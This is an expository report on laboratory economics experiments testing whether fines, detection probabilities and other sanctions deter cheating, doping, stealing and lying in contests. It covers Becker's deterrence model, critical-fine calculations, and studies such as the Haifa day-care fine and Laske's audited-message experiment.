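# Testing whether larger fines deter cheating in laboratory contests

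## Fines, contests and how cheating is studied in the laboratory

In a contest, people spend effort to win a prize, or a share of one, that depends on how they perform relative to others. Sports events, promotion races inside firms and patent races are all contests. A contestant can often improve the odds by a forbidden act, such as taking a banned drug or reporting false results. This report calls any such act cheating, but treats sabotage, which lowers a rival's performance, as a separate offence. Organisers respond with tests and penalties. The simplest penalty is a fine, which a caught contestant has to pay whatever happens to the prize. To find out whether fines deter cheating, economists run small contests for real money in a laboratory, give people a way to cheat, and vary the fine, the chance of detection and the prize.

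The theory behind these experiments began with crime in general. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits it if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. Offenders, on this view, differ from other people in their costs and benefits and not in their basic motives. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

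p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the gain, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and U the function that turns money into utility. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pf. The product pf is the expected fine, and the offence pays only if the gain is larger. With a gain of $100 and a one-in-ten chance of conviction, any fine above $1,000 should deter. Doubling the fine then does exactly as much as doubling the probability. Since police and courts cost money while a fine merely moves it from one pocket to another, Becker concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy pairs a very low probability with a very high fine.

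In this calculation, Y is fixed. A tax evader saves the same sum whether or not the neighbours evade. In a contest, the gain from cheating depends on what rivals do, because a drug that would help an athlete beat clean rivals may only bring the athlete level with doped ones. A fine can therefore affect cheating in two ways. It makes cheating more expensive for each contestant, and it can also change the gain from cheating by changing how often rivals cheat.

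### Three forms of contest

Experimenters mostly use three rules for turning effort into reward. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) put all three in a single model in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*. In a two-player contest, the players spend efforts e₁ and e₂ competing for a prize V.

In a rank-order tournament the better performer takes everything. Performance is effort multiplied by a random term ε, which stands for luck, so

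probability that player 1 wins = Pr(e₁ε₁ > e₂ε₂).

A Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle in which effort buys tickets. In its plain version, without luck in performance,

probability that player 1 wins = e₁ / (e₁ + e₂).

A shared-prize contest uses the same fraction but pays it out as a share:

player 1 receives V · e₁ / (e₁ + e₂).

If player 1 exerts an effort of 30, player 2 exerts 20 and the prize is 100, player 1 has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole prize in a Tullock contest. In a shared-prize contest, player 1 receives 60 with certainty. In a tournament without luck, player 1 wins the whole prize by exerting the higher effort.

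A risk-neutral player who cares only about money should choose the same effort in the raffle and the shared prize, since the average reward is the same. Cason and colleagues set a prize of 100 and a cost of e²/100 for effort e. When luck played a small part, predicted effort was 70.7 in the tournament and 34.6 in the other two forms. When luck played a larger part, it was 50.0 in the tournament and 31.1 in the others. Subjects did exert the most effort in the tournament, but in the other two forms they typically spent more than predicted, and they spent more in the raffle than when they shared the prize. Subjects with a stronger measured taste for winning tried harder in every form. If people value winning beyond the prize money, cheating to win is worth more to them than the money alone suggests, and a fine calculated from the money may be too small to deter it.

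These formulas represent cheating as an advantage. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, Wu and Bayer (2025) multiplied a cheater's effort by a factor greater than one. Their experiment used a factor of two, so a lone cheater who works as hard as the rival takes two-thirds of the prize instead of half. In a tournament or a raffle, the experimenter can also set the advantage directly, as a higher probability of winning.

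### The critical fine

The simplest case has two equal players and a prize V that only one of them can win. If both cheat or neither does, each wins with probability ½. A lone cheater wins with probability q, which is greater than ½. The organiser catches a cheater with probability p, and a caught cheater pays a fine F but keeps the prize.

Suppose the rival is clean. Staying clean is worth V/2 on average and cheating is worth qV − pF, so before the fine cheating gains (q − ½)V. Now suppose the rival cheats. Staying clean is worth (1 − q)V and cheating is worth V/2 − pF. Before the fine the gain is V/2 − (1 − q)V, which is again (q − ½)V. The rival's choice drops out. A contestant who cares only about average earnings is indifferent when the expected fine equals this gain, which gives the critical fine:

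F* = (q − ½)V / p

With V = 100, q = 0.8 and p = 0.25, cheating gains a player 30, so the critical fine is 30/0.25 = 120. Both players should cheat if the fine is below 120, and neither should if it is above.

One doubtful assumption is that contestants care only about money. In *The Economics of Doping*, Berentsen (2002) gave each athlete a cost of doping that reflects, among other things, a dislike of cheating. If that dislike is equivalent to losing an amount m, the critical fine falls to ((q − ½)V − m)/p, and m = 10 lowers it from 120 to 80. People with different scruples have different critical fines, so in a real group cheating may decline gradually as the fine rises, instead of stopping abruptly at one critical fine as in the formula.

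The other assumption is that a caught cheater keeps the prize. Under the Olympic rules that Berentsen analysed, an athlete who tests positive is also disqualified and loses the prize, so this penalty grows with the prize.

The gain from cheating can also depend on whether the rival cheats. Take Wu and Bayer's shared prize of 90, with cheating doubling the force of effort, and suppose each side has one contestant, who keeps that side's whole share. Both contestants put in less effort when only one of them cheats, and the payoffs here account for this. After effort costs, each nets 22.5 if both are clean and, before fines, 22.5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater nets 40 before fines and the clean rival 10. Cheating therefore gains 17.5 against a clean rival but only 12.5 against another cheat. With a detection probability of 25 per cent, the critical fine is 70 against a clean rival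 and 50 against a cheat. For any fine in between, the game has several equilibria, which are discussed in a later section.

### Equilibrium and mixed equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own choice. The table below shows average earnings in the simple case where the fine is 60 (half the critical level) and the expected fine is 15. Player A's earnings come first in each cell.

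| | B stays clean | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays clean** | 50, 50 | 20, 65 |
| **A cheats** | 65, 20 | 35, 35 |

Each player earns 15 more by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and earn 35 each, when they could have earned 50 each by staying clean. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. If the fine rises to 160, the expected fine becomes 40. A player facing a clean rival then earns 40 by cheating and 50 by staying clean, and staying clean is also the better choice against a rival who cheats.

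Economists before Berentsen had treated doping as a prisoner's dilemma of this sort. He showed that this description fits only if the players have equal prospects. In one example, a favourite beats an underdog 70 per cent of the time when both are clean or both cheat. The favourite's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent if only the favourite cheats, while the underdog's rises from 30 to 60 per cent if only the underdog cheats. An expected fine can replace the cost of doping in Berentsen's model. With a prize of 100 and an expected fine of 15, the earnings are as follows, with the favourite's listed first:

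| | Underdog stays clean | Underdog cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourite stays clean** | 70, 30 | 40, 45 |
| **Favourite cheats** | 65, 20 | 55, 15 |

No cell is stable. If both players are clean, the underdog wants to cheat. Once the underdog cheats, the favourite wants to cheat too. The underdog then does better to stay clean and avoid the fine, which leaves the favourite with no reason to cheat, so both are clean again.

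The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player cheats with a fixed probability. That probability has to leave the *other* player indifferent between cheating and not cheating, since players randomise only between options of equal value. If the favourite cheats 75 per cent of the time, the underdog earns 22.5 on average from either choice. If the underdog cheats 25 per cent of the time, the favourite earns 62.5 on average from either. The favourite therefore cheats three times as often as the underdog, although cheating adds less to the favourite's chances against a clean opponent.

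Raising the fine from 60 to 100 increases the expected fine from 15 to 25. By the same calculation, the favourite now cheats 25 per cent of the time and the underdog 75 per cent, so the overall cheating rate is the same as before. An experimenter who looked only at that rate would record no effect of the fine, even though both players had changed their behaviour a great deal. In a related model with audits, Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments*, found a similar reversal in that the leading player has more incentive to cheat than the trailing player when audits are unlikely, but less when they are likely.

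### Why the laboratory

Records from real contests can hardly test predictions of this kind, because they omit undetected cheating. The best figures Berentsen could find on doping came from 24 accredited laboratories that analysed more than 100,000 athletes' samples, of which around 1.6 per cent were positive. That rate depends on both how many athletes dope and how well the tests work. If there are no false positives, it could mean that 2 per cent of athletes dope and tests detect 80 per cent of them, or that 16 per cent dope and tests detect 10 per cent of them. The second case was plausible for some substances, because the tests of the time could not distinguish certain drugs from hormones that the body produces itself.

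Fines are also hard to study in the field because sports bodies and regulators rarely vary them at random. A federation that doubles its fines after a scandal is likely to test more in the same season, and its athletes will have heard about the scandal. If fewer samples then come back positive, the cause may be the fine, the extra testing, the publicity, or a switch to drugs that laboratories cannot detect. Becker could cite early estimates from American state data in which seven serious felonies were less common where conviction was more likely and punishment heavier. But those states differed in many other ways, and burglary at least has a victim who may report it, while doping usually has nobody who knows to complain.

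In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the exact fine and probability of detection, and records every act of cheating, whether or not it is caught. Each version of the experiment, such as one with a high fine or one with a low fine, is called a treatment. The experimenter assigns participants to treatments at random, so if the groups are large enough, differences in cheating between them can be attributed to the fine.

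### How a session runs

Wu and Bayer's procedure is typical. They recruited 248 people through an online system and ran 12 sessions at the University of Adelaide. Participants sat at randomly assigned computers while the experimenter read the instructions aloud, and had to answer control questions correctly before starting. In each of 20 rounds, they chose whether to cheat, saw what the other side had done, chose an effort level, and learned whether the computer had caught their own side and how the prize had been split. The screen showed amounts in experimental currency units (ECU), ten to the Australian dollar, so the prize of 90 ECU was worth nine dollars. A session took about 80 minutes, and participants earned 26.23 dollars on average, including five for showing up.

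Experimenters pay participants to control what they want. In *Experimental methods*, a 2026 review of the field's working rules, Gneezy traces this idea to Vernon Smith's 1976 induced-value theory. If participants prefer more money to less, their choices determine how much they get, and money outweighs their other motives, the experimenter knows what each outcome is worth to them and can calculate an equilibrium. Gneezy doubts that the last condition holds where moral feelings are strong, and they may well be strong in an experiment on cheating.

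Experimental economists also refuse to lie to their subjects. The rule is useful here because a participant who disbelieves an announced 25 per cent chance of detection responds to a different expected fine, which nobody can observe.

Charness, Gneezy and Henderson (2018), in *Experimental methods*, distinguish between stated and real effort. With stated effort, a participant picks a number and pays for it according to a known schedule. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, for example, an effort of 50 cost 25. With real effort, the participant works at a task, such as solving mazes, and performance determines the outcome. Real effort is closer to work outside the laboratory, but some people enjoy mazes and others tire of them, so the experimenter doesn't know what effort costs them. The experimenter can then only guess at a critical fine that depends on effort costs, like the ones in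 the shared-prize example.

Experiments also differ in how participants cheat. In Wu and Bayer's experiment, participants selected cheating as an option, the computer doubled the force of their effort, and a random draw decided whether they were fined. Other experiments let people actually lie. In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007) had students solve mazes on a computer and gave them illegitimate ways to improve their results. According to the magazine GOOD, 65 students in Barcelona worked for 30 minutes. Half earned money for every maze they solved, and the other half earned money only if they came first in a group of six. Save Our Schools' *Does Competition Improve Performance?* reports that students could overstate their score at the end, but a hidden program took a screenshot at every mouse click. Weaker performers were more likely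 to cheat, and cheated in more ways.

In *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016) also let people lie about a real task, and asked who chooses to enter contests where lying is possible. They found no evidence that contests disproportionately attract people inclined to cheat, though the contests also failed to select the best performers.

A false report is plainly dishonest. It is less certain that choosing a menu item offered in the instructions is dishonest, and a later section discusses this doubt. But the menu has a large practical advantage for testing fines. Everyone knows the gain from cheating, the detection probability and the fine, so the experimenter can calculate the critical fine before the session and set the fine below it in one treatment and above it in another. The students with the score sheet, by contrast, chose how far to exaggerate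 and did not know that anyone could check.

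## Fine size: what a change in the fine can show

Whether fines deter cheating is really three questions, and an experiment can answer one of them while leaving the others open:

1. Does any sanction reduce cheating, compared with no sanction?
2. Does a larger fine reduce cheating more than a smaller one?
3. Does behaviour change at the critical fine?

In the previous section's contest, cheating gains a player 30 and the organiser detects a quarter of cheats, so the critical fine is 120. If people cheat less under a fine of 160 than under no fine, the fine works, but a fine of 40 might have worked just as well. Comparing 40 with 160 shows whether the larger fine deters more. It doesn't show that cheating drops sharply at 120, because it may have declined steadily between 40 and 160.

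### Step or slope

If contestants care only about their average earnings, theory predicts that they will all cheat when the fine is below 120 and that none will when it is above 120. Raising the fine from 40 to 80, or from 160 to 320, should therefore not change how many contestants cheat. An experimenter who compared fines of 40 and 80 and found no difference could easily mistake the result for evidence that fines don't work, even though the theory predicts it.

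Differences in scruples turn the step into a slope. Suppose that the dislike of cheating, m in the earlier formula, varies evenly across the group, from 0 for the least scrupulous person to 30 for the most. At a fine of F, only people whose m is below 30 − 0.25F cheat, and their share of the group is

(30 − 0.25F) / 30 = 1 − F/120

Raising the fine from 40 to 80 now cuts cheating from two-thirds of the group to one-third. The last few cheats stop when the fine reaches 120.

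Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Suppose a person with 50 points can try to take another 90, with a 70 per cent chance of failing and being fined. A risk-neutral person is indifferent at a fine of about 39, where the expected gain of 27 equals the expected fine. Dislike of risk is commonly represented by making utility the square root of a person's points, which lowers the critical fine to only about 25. If a group contains both kinds of people, cheating falls in two steps as the fine rises, and if it contains people with many degrees of caution, the decline is close to gradual.

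Two fines are therefore too few to tell a step from a slope. With fines of 60 and 160, the step account predicts that cheating will fall from 100 per cent to zero, and the slope formula predicts a fall from 50 per cent to zero. An experimenter who finds an intermediate figure can reconcile it with either account by allowing for mistakes. Adding a third treatment with a fine of 100 helps a good deal, because the step account predicts as much cheating at 100 as at 60, whereas the slope formula predicts a drop from 50 to 17 per cent.

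### The pension fund experiment

An experiment can reveal a lot about sanctions without varying the size of a fine, as a study of doping penalties shows. Wu (2019), in *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests*, tested a proposal to make athletes pay part of their winnings into a pension fund, which they get back after retirement only if they have never been caught doping. Wu, Bayer and Lenten later published the work as *Conditional pension funds to combat cheating in sporting contests* (2020). Such a fund is useful partly because it can punish doping that laboratories learn to detect only years later, but the experiment did not include delayed detection.

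The 270 participants competed in groups of three, which stayed together for three periods. In each period, they first decided whether to dope and then added up strings of digits, which grew longer with every correct answer. They could stop whenever they liked and earned one ECU for each second left of the four minutes, so effort had a real cost. A player's performance was the number of sums solved, multiplied by an assigned ability of 2, 3 or 4 and, for dopers, by a further 1.2. The prize of 600 ECU was then split by the rule

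prize share = 200 + 6 × (own performance − average performance of the other two).

One treatment had no sanction. In the other three, a doper had a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, and the penalty varied. In the fine treatment, a caught player lost that period's prize share. Wu calls this a fine, but it is disqualification, since the player paid nothing more. In the ban treatment, a caught player kept the current share, sat out the next period and received 110 ECU for that period. In the fund treatment, 35 per cent of every prize share went into an account, and a player caught even once lost the whole balance.

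Players doped in 87 per cent of decisions when there was no sanction, 17.5 per cent with fines, 31 per cent with bans and 11 per cent with the fund. All three sanctions greatly reduced doping, and fines and the fund both worked clearly better than bans. The evidence that the fund works better than fines is weaker. A comparison of group averages gives a p-value of 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. In Wu's regressions, which allow for differences between individuals, the p-value is between 0.07 and 0.08. *Testing conditional superannuation as an anti-doping policy supplement for safeguarding athlete health* (2020), a letter about a pilot test of the policy, states without qualification that the fund outperforms both fines and bans, which is more than these figures support.

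For the comparison to be about the form of the sanction, all three had to cost a doper the same on average. Disqualification costs 0.3 of a prize share. A ban costs the next prize share and also the money for unused time, so equality requires paying banned players the value of that time, which came to 110 ECU in the fine treatment. The fund is harder to match because the loss depends on how often people dope, as nobody can lose the same balance twice. Wu took the doping rate from the fine treatment, where 11 of 63 players doped in each period. If θ is this rate and λ the share of winnings that goes into the fund, the condition is

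[1 − (1 − 0.3θ)³] · λ = 0.3θ

The term in brackets is the chance of getting caught at least once in three periods, about 15 per cent. The right-hand side is the chance of getting caught in a single period, about 5 per cent, so λ is 35 per cent.

The match holds only for people who dope as often as the players in the fine treatment did. If all prize shares are equal, someone who dopes in every period expects to lose 0.9 of a share through disqualification but only 0.69 through the fund. The fund was therefore the milder sanction for a habitual doper, yet it deterred doping at least as well as disqualification did. Wu suggests that players may have been more reluctant to risk money already in their account than a prize they had not yet received.

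Bans failed because they took effect in the following contest, so doping in the third and last period carried no penalty. During the first two periods, players doped about as rarely under bans as under the other sanctions, but in the last period the rate jumped to 60 per cent. Once Wu allowed for this jump, bans did no worse than fines or the fund. Perhaps more surprisingly, 40 per cent still stayed clean in the last period, while in the treatment without sanctions fewer than 20 per cent did so in any period. A few dopers missed the last period because they were serving a ban, but too few to explain the difference. Two periods under a rule against doping may have left some players with a habit of staying clean, or a sense that they ought to.

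Wu chose the linear prize rule because the rest of the experiment was already complicated and a harder formula might have confused participants. The drawback, as Wu acknowledges, is that the gain from doping, before any sanction, doesn't depend on whether rivals dope, although in most real contests it does. A player with ability 3 who solves nine sums, roughly the average, gains 32 ECU by doping, whatever the others do.

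In the same example, if all three players solve nine sums and the other two are clean, the player with ability 3 earns 200 by staying clean. Doping would bring 232 with a probability of 70 per cent and nothing otherwise, or 163 on average. Doping also loses money for the players with abilities 2 and 4. Disqualification was thus already more than severe enough that a typical player should stop doping, and on the step account a harsher penalty would have changed nothing. Wu tested neither a harsher penalty nor a milder one, so the experiment shows that sanctions work better than none and that their form matters, but it cannot show whether a larger fine deters more than a smaller one.

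### Small fines that backfire

Under both the step and the slope accounts, a fine either reduces the behaviour it punishes or has no effect. In a well-known field study, however, a fine increased it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents often collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and less than a babysitter charged for an hour. Late arrivals at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week to 16. After the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, late arrivals remained high, averaging almost 19 a week. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average stayed between 8 and 10.

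*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reproduced the result with changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who could also telephone the managers to ask about the study.

*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, summarises one explanation, which is that the fine turned extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the service. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on information. The contract had not said what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents could take the fine as a sign that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced, and removing it did not revive the fear. Gneezy and Rustichini also thought a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late.

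The information explanation can explain little in a laboratory contest, because participants know the fine and the detection probability before they decide. But a fine could still make cheating feel like something they are allowed to buy. Hörisch and Strassmair (2008), in *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, looked for such an effect with 258 students in Mannheim. Half of them were passive and started with 90 points. Each of the others started with 50 and could take any amount from a passive partner. If the computer detected the taking, the partner kept everything and the taker paid a fine that did not depend on how much they had tried to take.

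The table shows the results for people who had not yet played under any other sanction. A person who takes nothing keeps 50 points, so a risk-neutral person who cares only about money should take all 90 wherever the third column exceeds 50.

| Detection probability | Fine | Average earnings from taking 90 | Average amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 140 | 65 |
| 60% | 6 | 82.4 | 70 |
| 50% | 25 | 82.5 | 68 |
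| 60% | 20 | 74 | 82 |
| 70% | 40 | 49 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 36 | 24 |

People took the most under an intermediate sanction, and only the harshest one reduced taking significantly. Hörisch and Strassmair explain this by dividing people into two types. About half took everything, or nearly everything, when there was no sanction, and these selfish people behave roughly as Becker's theory predicts. The rest took only part of the 90 points. Hörisch and Strassmair suggest that a small sanction weakens these people's concern for fairness and they begin to treat the decision as a gamble. Alternatively, fair-minded people may care about how the two players fare on average, and so try to take more to make up for the chance that the taking fails. Hörisch and Strassmair prefer the first explanation because the effect continued after the sanction was removed. People who had first played under a small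 sanction then took 81 points without one, compared with 65 for those who started without one. The published version, *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* (2012), keeps the conclusion that small sanctions backfire for fair-minded people.

The finding deserves some caution. The comparison between no sanction and an intermediate sanction involved only 19 people in one treatment and 18 in the other. When Hörisch and Strassmair repeated these two treatments with the words "stealing" and "penalty" in the instructions, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The penalty still backfired for some people, as more than 30 per cent of those who played first without the penalty and then with it switched from taking part of the money to taking all of it.

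The sanctions also did not increase the number of people who stole. The share who took nothing was about 10 per cent or less in the first four treatments, a quarter in the fifth and nearly 70 per cent in the last. The increase was in how much people took, and the fixed fine encouraged this because anyone willing to risk it faced the same fine for taking 90 points as for taking 10. In most contest experiments a player either cheats or doesn't, so this kind of backfiring could not appear in the cheating rate.

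The experiment provides even weaker evidence on the size of a fine. Only two treatments differ in the fine alone, and both have a detection probability of 60 per cent. Both fines are below the risk-neutral critical value of 60, so the step account predicts no difference, but people took 70 points on average when the fine was 6 and 82 when it was 20. Another comparison suggests that a larger fine reduces taking. Nineteen people faced the fine of 6 first and then the fine of 20. Of the five who had taken part of the money under the smaller fine, one took everything when the fine rose, but most stopped taking anything.

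In other stealing experiments, sanctions have not backfired on average. Khadjavi (2014), in *Deterrence Works for Criminals*, compared a sanction with no sanction in a similar game, where people could take up to 10 units. With a 50 per cent chance of a fine, female students took 3.7 units on average instead of 6.5, and inmates of a German women's prison took 3.1 instead of 4.3. Khadjavi's fine rose with the amount taken, from about 1 unit for the smallest theft to almost 9 for the largest, so a risk-neutral thief did best by taking 6 units rather than all 10. This may be why the sanction reduced the amounts taken in Khadjavi's game but not in Hörisch and Strassmair's.

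The best evidence that larger fines reduce stealing comes from *Theft and Deterrence* (Harbaugh, Mocan and Visser, 2011). The study gave 116 high school and college students in Oregon 13 menus of possible thefts, each with its own loot, detection probability and fine. Not stealing was always an option, and the instructions referred openly to criminals and victims. The students could steal up to eight dollars, about half of a high school student's weekly spending money. An extra dollar on the fine lowered the probability of stealing by about 5 percentage points, and a 10 per cent higher fine reduced thefts by about 3 per cent. Yet 47 per cent of the students stole from every menu despite the fines.

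Harbaugh and colleagues' estimate shows whether people steal less when fines are larger, but not whether stealing falls gradually as the fine rises or drops abruptly at a critical fine. Their main regression fits a straight line, which would slope downwards in either case. To detect an abrupt drop, one would have to calculate the critical fine for each theft and check whether stealing falls sharply there.

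### Fines and tedious work

If fines deter only because people dislike paying them, another punishment that people dislike equally should deter equally well. Rizzolli and Tremewan tested this in *Hard labor in the lab* (2018) with 146 people in Vienna. Everyone first did a dull task, moving 96 sliders on a screen to the exact middle of their lines. They then made 13 choices between repeating the task and paying a sum between zero and six euros to avoid it. These choices showed how much each person would pay to avoid the work, which was 1.66 euros on average.

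Participants could then steal up to five euros from someone else. For one group, the punishment was another 96 sliders. For the other, it was a fine equal to the person's own valuation of that work, though participants didn't know where the figure came from. A lenient procedure punished 50 per cent of thieves and 10 per cent of honest people, and a severe one punished 90 per cent of thieves and 50 per cent of honest people. Stealing therefore raised the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points under both procedures. The table gives the share of people who stole.

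| Punishment | No sanction | Lenient procedure | Severe procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| Sliders | 75% | 63% | 49% |

The two groups already differed in the first column, before either had heard of a punishment, so the changes matter more than the levels. Under the severe procedure, 30 per cent of all the people who faced the sliders had stolen without a sanction but now stopped, compared with 17 per cent of those who faced the equivalent fine. This difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.067), and under the lenient procedure the two punishments stopped about the same share. Those who still stole under the severe procedure with sliders all took the full five euros, so the total stolen hardly differed between treatments. As in Mannheim, the punishment did not depend on the amount stolen, and those who accepted the risk took more.

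Rizzolli and Tremewan suspect that compulsory work expresses stronger disapproval than a fine, which people may see as a cost of doing business, and that a procedure that allows innocent people to be punished adds to that disapproval. Under the lenient procedure, the sliders deterred no more than the fines did. This counts against another explanation, that the fines were too low because participants understated how much they disliked the sliders, since the sliders should then have deterred more under both procedures.

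In this experiment, stealing five euros raised the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so a fine would have to exceed 12.50 euros (5/0.4) to deter a risk-neutral thief who cares only about money. The largest fine was 6.25 euros. If money were all that counted, everyone should have stolen the full five euros in every treatment. Yet many people did not, even without a sanction, and the punishments stopped some of the others. This is what we would expect if people have scruples of varying strength and even a small penalty is enough to deter some of them.

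Larger sanctions were associated with less stealing. Other things equal, a person facing the largest sanction was about 33 percentage points less likely to steal than one facing the smallest. But each person's sanction reflected how much they disliked the slider task, and Rizzolli and Tremewan did not assign the amounts at random. People who would pay six euros to avoid a dull task may differ from the rest in other ways, including how tempted they are to steal five euros.

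## Detection probability compared with fine size

An organiser can raise the expected fine by testing more often, without raising the fine itself. People have long disagreed about whether the probability of punishment or its severity deters more. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that certain punishment prevents crime better than severe punishment. In Becker's formula, probability and severity are interchangeable for a risk-neutral offender.

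The standard experiment varies the detection probability and the size of the fine while holding the expected fine constant. In the contest with a critical fine of 120, the organiser detects a quarter of cheats, so the expected fine is 30. Detecting half of them and fining each one 60 gives the same expected fine. If people cheat less in one case than in the other, something besides the expected fine must matter to them.

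### What attitudes to risk predict

Suppose a person has 100 points and can either spend some to obey a rule or break it and risk a fine. The table compares a rare large fine with a frequent small one. Utility is again the square root of points for the risk-averse person and the square of points for the risk-seeking person. The last two rows give the guaranteed number of points that each person would value as much as breaking the rule.

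| Value of breaking the rule | Fine 100, detection 10% | Fine 20, detection 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 90 | 90 |
| Risk-averse person | 81 | 89.7 |
| Risk-seeking person | 94.9 | 90.6 |

The rare large fine is worse for the risk-averse person, while the frequent small one is worse for the risk-seeking person. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, derives the general condition. With income y, a proportional rise in the detection probability deters more than an equal proportional rise in the fine if

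[U(y) − U(y − F)] / F > U′(y − F)

The left side is the average utility lost per point of the fine, and the right side is the utility lost from the last point. A risk-averse person loses more utility with each additional point, so the right side is larger and the fine deters more.

These differences affect behaviour only when a person is nearly indifferent between obeying and breaking the rule. If obeying costs 15, leaving 85 for certain, risk-neutral and risk-seeking people break the rule under both arrangements, and risk-averse people obey only under the large fine. If obeying costs 8, risk-neutral and risk-averse people obey under both, and only risk-seeking people behave differently between the two. An experimenter who finds no difference may therefore have picked a cost at which no participant was close to indifferent.

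People may also misjudge the probabilities. In prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people act as if a probability p were

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With the probability-weighting parameter δ estimated at 0.61, people treat a 5 per cent chance of detection as about 13 per cent and a 50 per cent chance as about 42 per cent. Raising detection from 5 to 50 per cent therefore multiplies the expected fine by ten but the weight people give to being caught by only about three. Overweighting small probabilities makes a rare large fine seem worse than it is, and so does risk aversion, so finding that larger fines deter more than higher detection probabilities would not show which of the two is the cause.

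### Lying for money

Laske (2018), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports a large experiment, run with Silvia Saccardo, that crossed two fines with four detection probabilities. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A sender saw the roll of a ten-sided die and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then picked a number. The sender got 15 dollars if the receiver picked the true number and 25 dollars otherwise. A wrong pick reduced the receiver's payoff by the same 10 dollars. A liar whose message was audited lost either 12.50 dollars or the whole 25. Only one sender in twenty, drawn at random, received these sums.

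Without audits, 52 per cent of senders lied. The table shows the share who lied in the other treatments. Each of these had about 150 senders, who saw only one fine and one detection probability.

| Detection probability | Fine of $12.50 | Fine of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| 25% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 23.0% |

The larger fine reduced lying, while a tenfold increase in the detection probability had no visible effect. Two pairs of treatments had the same expected fine within each pair but different fine sizes. At an expected fine of 1.25 dollars, 25 per cent lied under the large fine and 33 per cent under the small one (p = 0.10). At 6.25 dollars, the figures were 23 and 34 per cent (p = 0.03).

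A lie gains 10 dollars and the expected small fine never exceeds 6.25, so a risk-neutral person who cares only about money should lie at every detection probability. This makes the flat column for the small fine less surprising. The large fine gives a better test, because raising detection from 25 to 50 per cent raises the expected fine from 6.25 to 12.50 dollars, which exceeds the gain from lying. The lying rate nevertheless stays at 23 per cent. Laske calculates that prospect theory with standard parameters predicts a switch to honesty at a detection probability of about 20 per cent, but the lying rate does not drop there either.

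Senders may not have known whether a 10 per cent chance of being checked, for example, was high or low. In further treatments, they learned only that some messages would be checked. In those treatments, 31 per cent lied under the small fine and 19 per cent under the large one, about the same as when they knew the probability.

Senders responded to the probability of detection when they could compare several probabilities. When each sender chose a message for all four, lying fell from 44 per cent at the lowest probability to 18 per cent at the highest under the small fine, and from 20 to 3 per cent under the large one. Making several decisions was not enough to produce this response, because senders who saw both fines but only one probability still ignored the probability. However, seeing four probabilities together may also suggest to people that they should give different answers. Even senders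 who saw all four probabilities reacted more to the size of the fine than to the probability. At an expected fine of 1.25 dollars, 20 per cent lied under the large fine and 38 per cent under the small one (p = 0.006).

Experience had a similar but weaker effect. Another 929 people took part in a 20-round version in which senders learned after each round whether they had been audited. In the first round, lying was again unrelated to the detection probability. In the remaining rounds, 30 per cent of messages under the small fine were lies when the detection probability was 5 per cent, and 19 per cent were lies when it was 50 per cent. Under the large fine, the figures were 16 and 12 per cent. Contrary to Laske's expectation, people who were rarely audited did not lie more over time. The tests treat every message as independent, although each sender sent 19 of them, so the smaller difference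 is less certain than its p-value suggests.

### Very small probabilities

If people react to the presence of audits rather than their frequency, even a tiny detection probability should deter some of them. Henderson (2024) tested a probability of 1 per cent in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*. Online participants saw the result of a virtual coin flip and could earn about 50 cents more by misreporting it. Of those who had something to gain by lying, 23.8 per cent cheated without audits, 15.5 per cent when they faced a 1 per cent chance of losing a dollar, and 10.5 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent.

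The 1 per cent audit reduced the average gain from cheating by one cent. Its effect is only marginally significant (p = 0.10), with about 120 people in each group, but it is large for a one-cent change. Overweighting of small probabilities can hardly explain all of it. By the formula above, people treat a 1 per cent chance as 5 to 6 per cent, which turns the one cent into five or six, still far below 50. Henderson also points out that people who overweight small probabilities should respond to a 1 per cent chance of a one-dollar reward for honesty, but that treatment did not reduce cheating. Henderson considers fear of punishment, which may depend little on the odds, as one possible explanation. The fine was always one dollar, so the study cannot compare the effect of detection probability with that of fine size.

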